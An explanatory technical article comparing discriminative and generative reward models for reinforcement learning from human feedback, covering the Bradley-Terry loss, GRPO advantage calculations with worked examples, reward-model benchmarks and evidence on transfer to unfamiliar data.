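# Discriminative and Generative Reward Models: Why Better Ranking Has Not Reliably Meant Better Reinforcement Learning

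## What is a reward model, and what does reinforcement learning need from it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges a language model's answers, so that developers can train the language model on those judgements. It stands in for people, who could not read and mark every answer that a training run produces. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for one: selecting data for fine-tuning, training the language model, and choosing among finished answers. Most early reward models were discriminative, meaning that they output a single number for an answer. Many newer ones are generative and write their judgement as text.

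Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn more reward in future. Sometimes a short program can compute the reward, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or by running unit tests on a piece of code. Most of what people ask of a chatbot can't be checked this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise the slides and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one suggests a single run-through and then some rest. Many people could say at once which reply they would rather receive, but hardly anyone could write a rule that picks the better reply here and also works for recipes, cover letters and legal questions.

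Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by learning the rule from examples. Each example is a preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better one. The label may come from a person or from another language model, and Zhong and colleagues give the high cost of human labels as a main reason for using a model. The label usually doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. Lambert notes that even when raters provide that information, people commonly discard it and keep only "chosen" and "rejected".

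### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Developers begin with a language model that already follows instructions. During reinforcement learning, researchers call this model the policy, a term from older work on robots and games for whatever maps a situation to an action. The procedure then has five steps.

1. Collect preference pairs across a wide range of prompts.
2. Train the reward model on the pairs, so that it favours the chosen response over the rejected one.
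3. Take a fresh set of prompts and let the policy write one or more responses to each.
4. Score these new responses with the reward model.
5. Adjust the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so, then return to step 3.

OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which Lambert treats as the canonical recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples to teach the model to follow instructions, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reward model gives each response one reward, however long the response is. An agent in a video game may collect points at every move, but here the entire response counts as a single action, and one number is all the information the reward model can provide about it.

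Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, state the aim formally. They assume that some true reward exists, which reflects what people want and which nobody can observe directly. The reward model is a proxy for it. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward-model score − λ × KL(policy, initial policy)

where the average runs over the training prompts and over the responses that the policy is likely to give. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model that training started with, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty helps the policy to keep what it learned earlier. It also limits how hard the policy can push against the proxy, which matters because the whole procedure rests on a hope: that a higher score from the reward model will bring a higher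 true reward with it.

### Three uses of a reward model

Developers can use the same reward model in three ways, each of which relies on a different part of its output. An example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with three responses about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. Response 1 correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Response 2 changes only "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Response 3 repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, respectively.

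Only the order of the reward model's scores matters when choosing between two responses. This model scores the better of responses 1 and 2 higher by 0.01, which leads to the same choice as a gap of 10 would.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. No parameters change. Only the top choice matters, so a reward model could misorder all the other responses and still do this job perfectly. Best-of-n sampling fails with the three responses above because the reward model scores response 3 highest.

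Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every response, including the bad ones, because the policy has to learn what to avoid as well as what to repeat. The differences between rewards also matter because they set the size of each update, in a way that depends on the training algorithm.

### How rewards become updates

For each sampled response, the algorithms commonly used for RLHF compute the change in parameters that would make the response more probable, then multiply that change by the advantage, a number that measures how much better the response was than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, and doubling the advantage doubles the change in parameters.

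Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect from each point in a response. It derives the advantage from the difference between this prediction and the outcome. PPO also clips its updates, which means that once the probability of a piece of text has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction, the algorithm stops pushing it further on that batch.

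The additional network is usually about as large as the policy, which costs a good deal of memory and computation. The reward also normally arrives only at the end of a response, and this makes accurate predictions for every earlier point hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in its place. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their own average reward as the baseline. (The DeepSeek team sampled 64 for each question.) The advantage of response i is

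A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards of its group. Every token of the response, a token being a word or a fragment of one, receives the same advantage.

Take a group of four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 1.5, so the deviations from it are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their squares average 1.25, whose square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.118. Dividing gives these advantages:

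| Reward | Deviation from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.34 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.34 |

Training makes the two higher-reward responses more probable and the two lower-reward ones less probable. It weights the best response three times as heavily as the second best, because the best response's reward is three times as far above the mean. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, as statisticians do when estimating a standard deviation from a sample, would give about ±1.16 and ±0.39.

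Adding a constant to all four rewards doesn't change the advantages, because the mean rises by the same constant and the deviations and standard deviation stay the same. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages either, because the deviations and standard deviation scale by the same factor, which cancels. Rewards of 10, 12, 14 and 16 therefore yield the advantages in the table, as do rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503.

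A reward model for GRPO needs no fixed scale and no absolute notion of a good answer, since only comparisons within a group count. But dividing by the standard deviation also inflates tiny gaps. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ by thousandths through noise alone, GRPO still pushes the policy at full strength towards whichever scored higher. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses score alike. The scale of the rewards matters in that variant, since doubling them doubles every advantage. Both versions preserve the relative spacing of the rewards, so two reward models that put the responses in the same order can still train the policy differently.

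When all the rewards in a group are equal, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is zero. The policy then gets no signal from that prompt about which response to favour, even if the reward model is right to give full marks to four good answers.

The three responses about the cat show how an error in one score affects the whole group. If a policy had written all three, GRPO would turn their scores of 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66 into advantages of about −0.65, −0.76 and 1.41. Training would make the long wrong answer, response 3, more probable and the only correct answer less probable, almost as strongly as it would discourage the other wrong answer. The reward model ranked the correct answer above that other wrong answer, but its mistake about response 3 raised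 the group mean above both scores. If response 3 had scored 4.46, the correct answer would have had an advantage of about 1.22.

GRPO needs a number for each response before it can start, and a discriminative reward model produces one directly. Some generative reward models instead compare two responses and name the better one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *RRC* that these models don't produce a number for each response directly, so developers have to construct it from their judgements.

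### Measuring the ranker and measuring the policy

Researchers mostly evaluate reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model favours the response that the label marks as better:

ranking accuracy = pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected) / all pairs

Random guessing gets 50%. URM-LLaMa-3-8B also gets 50% on the question about the cat, because it scores the correct answer above only one of the two wrong ones. For a given set of pairs, accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so changes that preserve the order don't affect it, even if they would alter the GRPO advantages a good deal. Accuracy also depends on whose responses make up the pairs. Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark figure may mislead when the benchmark's responses differ much from those the policy writes during training.

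Three benchmarks of this kind appear repeatedly in papers on generative reward models. RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better response in four areas, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists as chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether the model can detect small errors in content when length and formatting may favour the wrong response. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether the model can distinguish correct from incorrect responses to difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions.

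Scores on these benchmarks go out of date quickly. When JudgeBench appeared, strong models such as GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, but *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a score of 80.5 or above for the newer model Kimi-K3. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, sets one correct response against three incorrect ones for most prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

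AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard instead measure how good the policy has become. In both, the policy answers a set of open-ended prompts, a language model judge compares its answers with those of a baseline model, and the score is how often the policy wins. Arena-Hard uses more demanding prompts. A higher win rate on either benchmark is evidence about people's preferences only to the extent that the judge's choices match them.

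A reward model's ranking accuracy predicts its performance in best-of-n sampling much better than it predicts the quality of a policy trained with it. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices. When they used 17 reward models for PPO training, the relationship was much weaker. Low scores still roughly predicted weak results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers did little to improve the policy because they were trained from a different base model.

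Other results conflict on whether a reward model that ranks responses better also trains better policies. Liu and colleagues report that scores on RM-Bench correlate strongly with the quality of policies after PPO, while *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among the top reward models. The question has become pressing for generative reward models. Wang and colleagues trained a generative and a discriminative model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked responses significantly better, but most of its lead disappeared when its judgements were used as the reward.

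## How do discriminative and generative reward models work?

Wang and colleagues compared a discriminative and a generative reward model in *RRC*, both built from the same language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Only the generative model learned from the explanations that human raters had written beside their labels. The two kinds of model also differ in how they turn the language model's computation into an output.

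A language model turns the text it has processed so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Its last layer normally converts the hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. A generative reward model keeps this last layer, while a discriminative reward model replaces it with a much smaller layer that has a single output.

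### The discriminative model

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example simple enough to trace through both kinds of model. A user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Response a is "Dolphin and shark." Response b is a full sentence that names sharks, whales and dolphins, one more animal than the user asked for.

A discriminative model scores response a as follows.

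1. The prompt and response a go into the language model (the backbone) as one piece of text.
2. The backbone computes its hidden state at the final token, by which point it has processed the entire response.
3. A linear layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products.
4. The sum is the score, r(x, y_a), where x stands for the prompt and y_a for the response.

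The same computation then runs for response b, with no information about response a. This design has changed little. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) used it with the language model Chinchilla, attaching one linear layer to the final token.

Since the data record only that a rater preferred a to b, training needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability of that choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

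P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of 0.5. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this rule to learn a reward from people's choices between one- to two-second video clips. It compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

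Training then minimises a loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the choice the rater made. For a pair in which the rater preferred a, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b))

Suppose the model scores the two ocean answers 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that a wins is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, and the strength of the push is one minus the predicted probability. The push is therefore 0.31 when the pair is ordered correctly and 0.69 when it is misordered.

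The loss for this one pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so it takes many similar pairs to establish how large the gap should be. If raters prefer answers like a to answers like b 69% of the time, a gap of 0.8 fits their choices best. A wider gap would raise the total loss on the pairs where they preferred the answer like b by more than it would lower the total loss on the rest.

### What the loss fixes and what it leaves open

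In the Bradley-Terry model, preference probabilities determine the differences between responses' scores but not the scores themselves. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a table of preferences among three responses that illustrates this. Response 2 beats response 1 with probability 9/10, response 3 beats response 1 with probability 2/3, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 9/11. Scores of 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69) for responses 1, 2 and 3 reproduce all of these probabilities. Scores of 100, 102.20 and 100.69 also work, because only differences enter the formula. Doubling the original scores doesn't work, because the model would then predict that response 2 beats response 1 about 99% of the time.

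Statisticians usually set the zero point by convention, for instance by requiring the scores to sum to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out that such a convention determines the scores only if the comparisons link all the items. Preference pairs don't link one prompt to another, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on questions about the ocean and subtracting 5 from every score on questions about cookery would not change the loss. A reward model is a single network that scores every prompt, so its scores are unlikely to shift this independently in practice, but the loss does not make a score of 3 on one prompt mean the same as a 3 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise concludes that scores in RLHF are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect them.

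Developers can supply a zero point if they collect more than preferences. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, raters could mark every option as bad, and training then treated the comparison as though it had included an imaginary option with a score of 0. In mathematics, each solution is right or wrong by itself, so discriminative models can learn from single solutions labelled correct or incorrect, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative Verifiers*. Such a model estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so 0.5 is supposed to mean the same thing on every problem.

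The lack of a fixed zero point does no harm in GRPO, because GRPO relies on the differences between scores within a group, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains those differences.

### The generative model

A pairwise generative model receives the ocean question and both answers together in one string, s. The string begins with an instruction, for example to judge the two responses on quality, relevance and clarity and to return "A" if the first is better or "B" if the second is. The user's prompt and the two responses follow. The language model then computes probabilities for the next token, as it would for any other text, and the probabilities of "A" and "B" express its preference.

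The loss is the standard one for language models:

−log π(w = label | s)

where π(w = label | s) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label token w after the string s. If raters preferred the first response and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37, the same as for the discriminative model above.

Generative reward models come in four basic kinds, depending on whether they evaluate one response or several at a time and whether they write out reasoning before the verdict.

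| | Verdict at once | Written reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (one response) | "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct | A critique, then "Yes" or "No", or a score |
| Pairwise (two responses) | "A" or "B" | An analysis of both responses, then "A" or "B" |

Zhang and colleagues built both pointwise kinds. The simpler model reads a problem, a solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes". The other model first writes out a step-by-step check of the solution. In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix plus the price of two other services, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. The solution being checked missed the word "each" and priced the bundle at $8. A discriminative model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative model calculated that the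 bundle should cost $16, marked the step as incorrect and answered "No". Because any one check may contain a mistake, the team had the model write 32 checks of each solution and averaged the probability of "Yes" over them, which gave this solution a score of 0.0015.

RM-R1 is a pairwise model that reasons before giving its verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instruct it to first classify the task as mainly reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, the model solves the problem itself and compares the two responses with its own solution. For a chat task, it writes criteria suited to the question, gives each a weight and a justification, and compares the responses on them, quoting or summarizing both. In both cases, it ends with "A" or "B" to indicate which response it prefers.

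Some verdicts carry more information than a single letter. *Think-RM* (2025) describes a version that answers with a whole number from −3 to 3, excluding 0. The sign indicates which response is better, and the size indicates by how much. Other models, called listwise models, judge a whole set of responses at once. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) object in *IRPM* that these models' scores can shift when the set changes.

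### Training a model to write judgements

A reward model that gives its verdict directly can learn from preference labels alone, but one that reasons first is harder to train because most preference datasets contain no written judgements. Developers either produce written judgements for the model to imitate or have the model generate its own and reward those that end in the right verdict.

To train by imitation, Chen and colleagues had a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a justification for the label on each labelled pair. They then trained their own model to reproduce the justification and the label, token by token, on about 8,700 examples. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write checks of mathematics solutions and discarded those that reached the wrong verdict. They found this filter too weak on its own, because a random "Yes" or "No" is right half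 the time. Giving the model a reference solution improved the checks.

A model can also learn from its own judgements. Mahan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write judgements, then fine-tuned it on those whose verdict matched the label. Its accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset was 67.4%, about the same as before training. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make one more probable relative to the other. Each pair contained a judgement that had reached the right verdict and one that had reached the wrong verdict. The model apparently learned something from the wrong judgements that it had not learned from the right ones alone.

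Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. The reward model now acts as the policy. It writes several judgements of the same pair, and a short program checks each verdict against the label. Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and trained with GRPO. Suppose the model writes eight judgements and six are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct judgement gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in a judgement gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the reasoning along with the verdict. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

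Because of the same property, a bonus used in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) had practically no effect. The training code gave the bonus to correct judgements when the model's majority verdict was right with the responses in both orders, which should have discouraged the model from favouring a response for its position. But the bonus doubled the reward of every correct judgement in a group and left the wrong ones at zero, so dividing by the standard deviation cancelled it.

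They compared training methods by testing a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of short stories. Reinforcement learning still worked much better than imitation.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own correct judgements | 60.7% |
| Imitating a 32-billion-parameter model's judgements | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 83.2% |

The labels in this test came from a larger judge model trained on votes by Reddit users, so the figures measure agreement with that judge. The order of the methods also agrees only partly with what Chen and colleagues found. They concluded that reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out the full reasoning ability of ordinary instruction-following models, so they added a stage of imitation before it. They skipped that stage for models that had already learned to reason at length. Qwen3 models come with a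 reasoning mode, which may be why Raychev and colleagues could do without the imitation stage.

Rewarding a model for its verdict checks its reasoning only loosely, because there are just two possible verdicts and the model can often pick the right one for a bad reason. In one example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both answers factually correct and praised the better one for its structure, whereas a human critic had rejected the other for historical inaccuracies. The paper reports that across several leading models, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, and for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 the figure was 44%. Another language model identified the flawed critiques by measuring how well each critique agreed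 with a human one, so some critiques counted as flawed may have made sound points that the human critic left out. Correct verdicts with flawed critiques were extremely rare in mathematics, where invalid reasoning hardly ever leads to the right answer. Adding a reward for agreement with human critiques improved both the critiques and the accuracy of the verdicts.

The label can also train a pointwise model, even though it compares two responses. Song and colleagues have the model write several critiques of the preferred response and several of the rejected one, each ending in a score. In one version of the method, the reward for a critique of the preferred response is the fraction of the rejected response's scores that are lower than its own. The reward for a critique of the rejected response is the fraction of the preferred response's scores that are higher than its own. Suppose the preferred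 response gets scores of 8, 7 and 5, and the rejected one gets 6, 4 and 4. The critique that gave 8 then gets a reward of 1, and the one that gave 5 gets two thirds. The critique that gave 6 also gets two thirds, because two of the preferred response's three scores are higher. This applies the Bradley-Terry idea to a model that writes its scores as text.

### How a pairwise model scores one response

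Developers commonly get a reward for each sampled response from a pairwise model by comparing it with a reference response to the same prompt. The reward is the probability that the sampled response is better, which can be read directly from the model's output as the probability of the preference token. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own answer under greedy decoding as the reference. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step.

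Language models often favour a response because of its position in the input, a tendency known as position bias. *GRAM* therefore puts the same two responses to the model in both orders and averages:

reward = ½ [π(A | sampled response first) + π(B | sampled response second)]

If the sampled response wins with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, its reward is the average, 0.70. A model that relied only on position and always gave the first response a 0.90 probability of winning would give the sampled response 0.90 in one order and 0.10 in the other. The average is 0.50, which correctly indicates no preference.

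Averaging the two orders removes the position bias but can also shrink the reward. Suppose that, without the bias, the model would prefer a response to the reference by a logit difference of 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. If the bias adds 2 to the difference in one order and subtracts 2 in the other, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, and they average 0.61. The model still prefers the response, but the margin above 0.5 is about half what it would be without the bias. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues avoid the second query by assigning the responses to the two positions at random, which evens out the bias over many comparisons but leaves it in each one.

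The probability isn't the only number available. Mahan and colleagues show that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the scores of a response and its reference equals the log-odds of preferring it:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that y beats the reference y_ref. Log-odds and probabilities always put responses in the same order, but they space them differently. Take three responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The probabilities are evenly spaced, so GRPO gives the middle response an advantage of 0. The log-odds are 0, 0.85 and 2.20, and with these as rewards the middle response gets about −0.19, so that training discourages it. The model has expressed the same preferences in both cases, and the formula that converts them into rewards decides what happens to the middle response.

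Some models write out their reasoning before they assign a probability to the label. The reasoning has usually reached a conclusion by then, so the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1.

### One loss for both kinds of model

The ocean example gave a loss of 0.37 for both kinds of model because both losses have the Bradley-Terry form. Wang and colleagues prove in *GRAM* that the generative loss has this form, plus one extra term from their label smoothing.

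Label smoothing means training towards a slightly uncertain target. Instead of a probability of 1 for the correct label, the target is 1 − ε, with the remaining ε on the wrong label. If "A" is correct, the loss becomes

L = −(1 − ε) log π(A | s) − ε log π(B | s)

Let Z_a and Z_b be the logits for the two labels, and let d = Z_a − Z_b. When "A" and "B" are the only options, softmax gives

π(A | s) = e^(Z_a) / (e^(Z_a) + e^(Z_b)) = σ(d)

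and π(B | s) = σ(−d). The logistic function has the property that σ(−d) = e^(−d) σ(d), so log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d. Substituting both into the loss gives

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε [log σ(d) − d] = −log σ(d) + εd

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with d in place of the difference between two scores. The second is a penalty that grows with d. When ε = 0, the penalty is zero, so the match with Bradley-Terry doesn't depend on smoothing.

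Without smoothing, the loss on a pair keeps falling as d grows, but smoothing gives it a minimum where σ(d) = 1 − ε. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the loss reaches its minimum of 0.33 at d = log 9, or about 2.20, and rises to 0.51 at d = 5. Training therefore does not push the model to become almost certain about any pair, and the team found that this helped it on data unlike its training set. The same algebra would apply to a discriminative model trained with smoothed labels, with d = r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b).

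The derivation shows that the two kinds of model can learn from a preference pair through the same function of a single number. It doesn't make the models equivalent, because they arrive at that number differently. A discriminative model computes two scores separately and subtracts. A generative model computes d from both responses together, and d need not be the difference between any two separate scores. Swapping the responses always reverses the sign of a difference between scores and leaves its size alone, but a generative model with position bias may favour the first response in both orders. A generative model may also prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, with d = 1 each time. Separate scores can't reproduce such a cycle, since

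(r_a − r_b) + (r_b − r_c) + (r_c − r_a) = 0

whatever the scores are. Mahan and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage and call the pairwise form "strictly more general". It helps if people's preferences really do depend on what they are comparing. It is less welcome when the model's judgements have to become one reward per response, because the reward then has to leave out whatever doesn't fit on a single scale.

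The proof also covers only models that output the label without reasoning first. A model trained to imitate written judgements also has a loss on every token of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the verdict uses sampled rewards, rather than this loss, to raise the probability of a correct verdict.

### Two meanings of "generative"

Statisticians used "generative" and "discriminative" with different meanings long before anyone built a reward model. The usual source is a 2001 paper by Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan that compared two standard classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression. In that tradition, a generative classifier models how the data arise. A generative spam filter learns what spam and ordinary mail look like and how common each is, then works out which one a given message is more likely to be. A discriminative filter learns the probability of the label given the message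 and doesn't model the messages themselves.

By that definition, both kinds of reward model are discriminative. Each learns the probability of a preference label given a prompt and its responses, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic regression loss applied to the difference between two scores. Mahan and colleagues describe the version of their model that doesn't write out reasoning as a language model used as a classifier. The version that does is also discriminative, because it still takes the responses as given and predicts what follows them. In work on reward models, "generative" means only that the model outputs its judgement as text.

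The abbreviation GenRM can also mislead, because Zhang and colleagues use it for a pointwise model that answers "Yes" or "No", while Mahan and colleagues use it for a pairwise model that picks between two responses.

Some training recipes include a step closer to the older meaning. Zhang and colleagues train their model to write correct solutions as well as check them, so that it learns what correct solutions look like. The model in *GRAM* learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt before it is trained on any preference labels. In both cases, the score still comes from the probability of a label given the response.

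## Why did research move to generative reward models, and do they rank better?

Researchers moved from discriminative to generative reward models in stages, as they ran into problems with the cost of labels, hard reasoning questions, and prompts unlike the training data.

### From human labels to written reasoning

The earliest work learned scalar rewards from people's choices. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 choices between video clips were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a reward formula. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries, because the usual automatic measures counted overlapping words and missed much of what readers care about. People preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by humans. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method to a wide range of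 instructions. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

All of this depended on human labels. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic removed them from harmlessness training by having a language model compare answers against a short list of written principles. A separate scalar model still learned from the language model's labels and supplied the reward. A year later, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges of chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another, which made it plausible to use a language model's judgment directly as the reward.

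A judge that developers only prompt doesn't learn from preference data, so in 2024 Zhang and colleagues (*Generative Verifiers*) and Mahan and colleagues (*Generative Reward Models*) trained language models on labelled examples to give their judgements as text. When Zhang and colleagues used their model to choose among sampled solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Mahan and colleagues found that their model matched Bradley-Terry models on data like the training set and did considerably better on other data.

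Researchers could by then compare the two kinds on shared tests. *RewardBench* (2024) provided a public leaderboard, which at first covered scalar classifiers and DPO-trained models, among others. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) then ranked 19 models of both kinds on more than 18,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o came first with 0.738, but the scalar model Starling-RM-34B came third with 0.712, and several generative models were near the bottom. GPT-4 Turbo had scored the responses used to build the pairs, which may have helped GPT-4o, a judge from the same family.

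In 2025 the success of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, suggested that reward models might also reason before giving a verdict, and several teams trained them to do so. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) list benchmark scores for these reasoning reward models beside those of scalar models.

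- DeepSeek-GRM writes principles suited to the question and then applies them. It can also sample several judgements and combine them, and with a second model to pick out the better ones its RewardBench score rose from 88.5 to 90.4.
- RM-R1, which solves reasoning problems itself before comparing the responses, scored 83.9 on RM-Bench. The best of the older scalar models in the same table scored 75.4.
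- Reward Reasoning Model scored 75.7 on JudgeBench, against 65.0 for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.
- J1, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 82.7 on RM-Bench in its 70-billion-parameter version.

All four learned mainly from whether their verdicts were correct. In 2026 several teams found that correct verdicts often came with poor reasons, and began to reward the reasons as well.

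Researchers have given several arguments for generative reward models. These models keep the language ability of the model they start from, can reason in writing, and can use more computation on difficult judgements. They also produce judgements that people can read, and they are said to transfer better to new data. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Transfer to unfamiliar data

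The cleanest comparison comes from *GRAM*, in which Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative and a generative reward model from the same language model on the same 400,000 preference pairs. The generative model answered "A" or "B" without writing any reasoning. They tested both models on 1,000 new pairs from Unified-Feedback, the dataset used for training, and on two other datasets, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, the latter of which covers harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty.

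| Accuracy (%) | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B discriminative | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 8B GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| 3B discriminative | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| 3B GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

At both sizes, the discriminative model did slightly better than the plain generative model on familiar data and worse on everything else. With 1,000 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the 2.5-point gap on familiar data. Chance couldn't plausibly account for the 5.9-point gap on RewardBench, where the 8B generative model led in all four categories, by between 4.7 points on safety and 7.9 on ordinary chat. The generative model's advantage here was in transferring to unfamiliar data, and written reasoning can't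 explain it because the model wrote none.

GRAM adds label smoothing and an extra training stage in which the model writes pairs of responses without preference labels. Smoothing alone raised the plain 8B model's RewardBench score only from 80.0 to 80.7, so most of the further rise to 85.1 seems to come from the extra stage.

A second experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues trained models to judge summaries using only 5,000 labelled pairs. Accuracy was 56.5% without the extra stage of training on unlabelled text and 71.6% with it. Accuracy was still 67.4% when they removed everything related to summaries from the unlabelled text, which means that much of what the model learned there was not specific to the task. A GRAM model already trained on general preference labels reached 75.6% with 3,000 labelled summary pairs, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000.

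It is less clear why the plain generative model transfers better. Wang and colleagues suggest that discriminative training overfits because the Bradley-Terry loss gives a capable language model a strong signal on a simple task. In their account, the generative model's input combines an instruction and two responses, and the extra variety makes it harder for the model to rely on quirks of the training set. They didn't test this explanation directly. A related idea is that discriminative training weakens the model's language ability, and they did train one discriminative baseline to keep generating text while it learned to score. The text training raised RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4% at 8B but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.2% at 3B. Preserving language ability may be part of the answer, but it didn't reliably close the gap.

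The comparison also changes two things at once, because the generative model outputs its verdict as text and processes both responses together. Some differences may be easier to detect side by side, such as a condition that only one response meets. Testing a discriminative model that also processes both responses together would help separate this effect from that of producing a text verdict.

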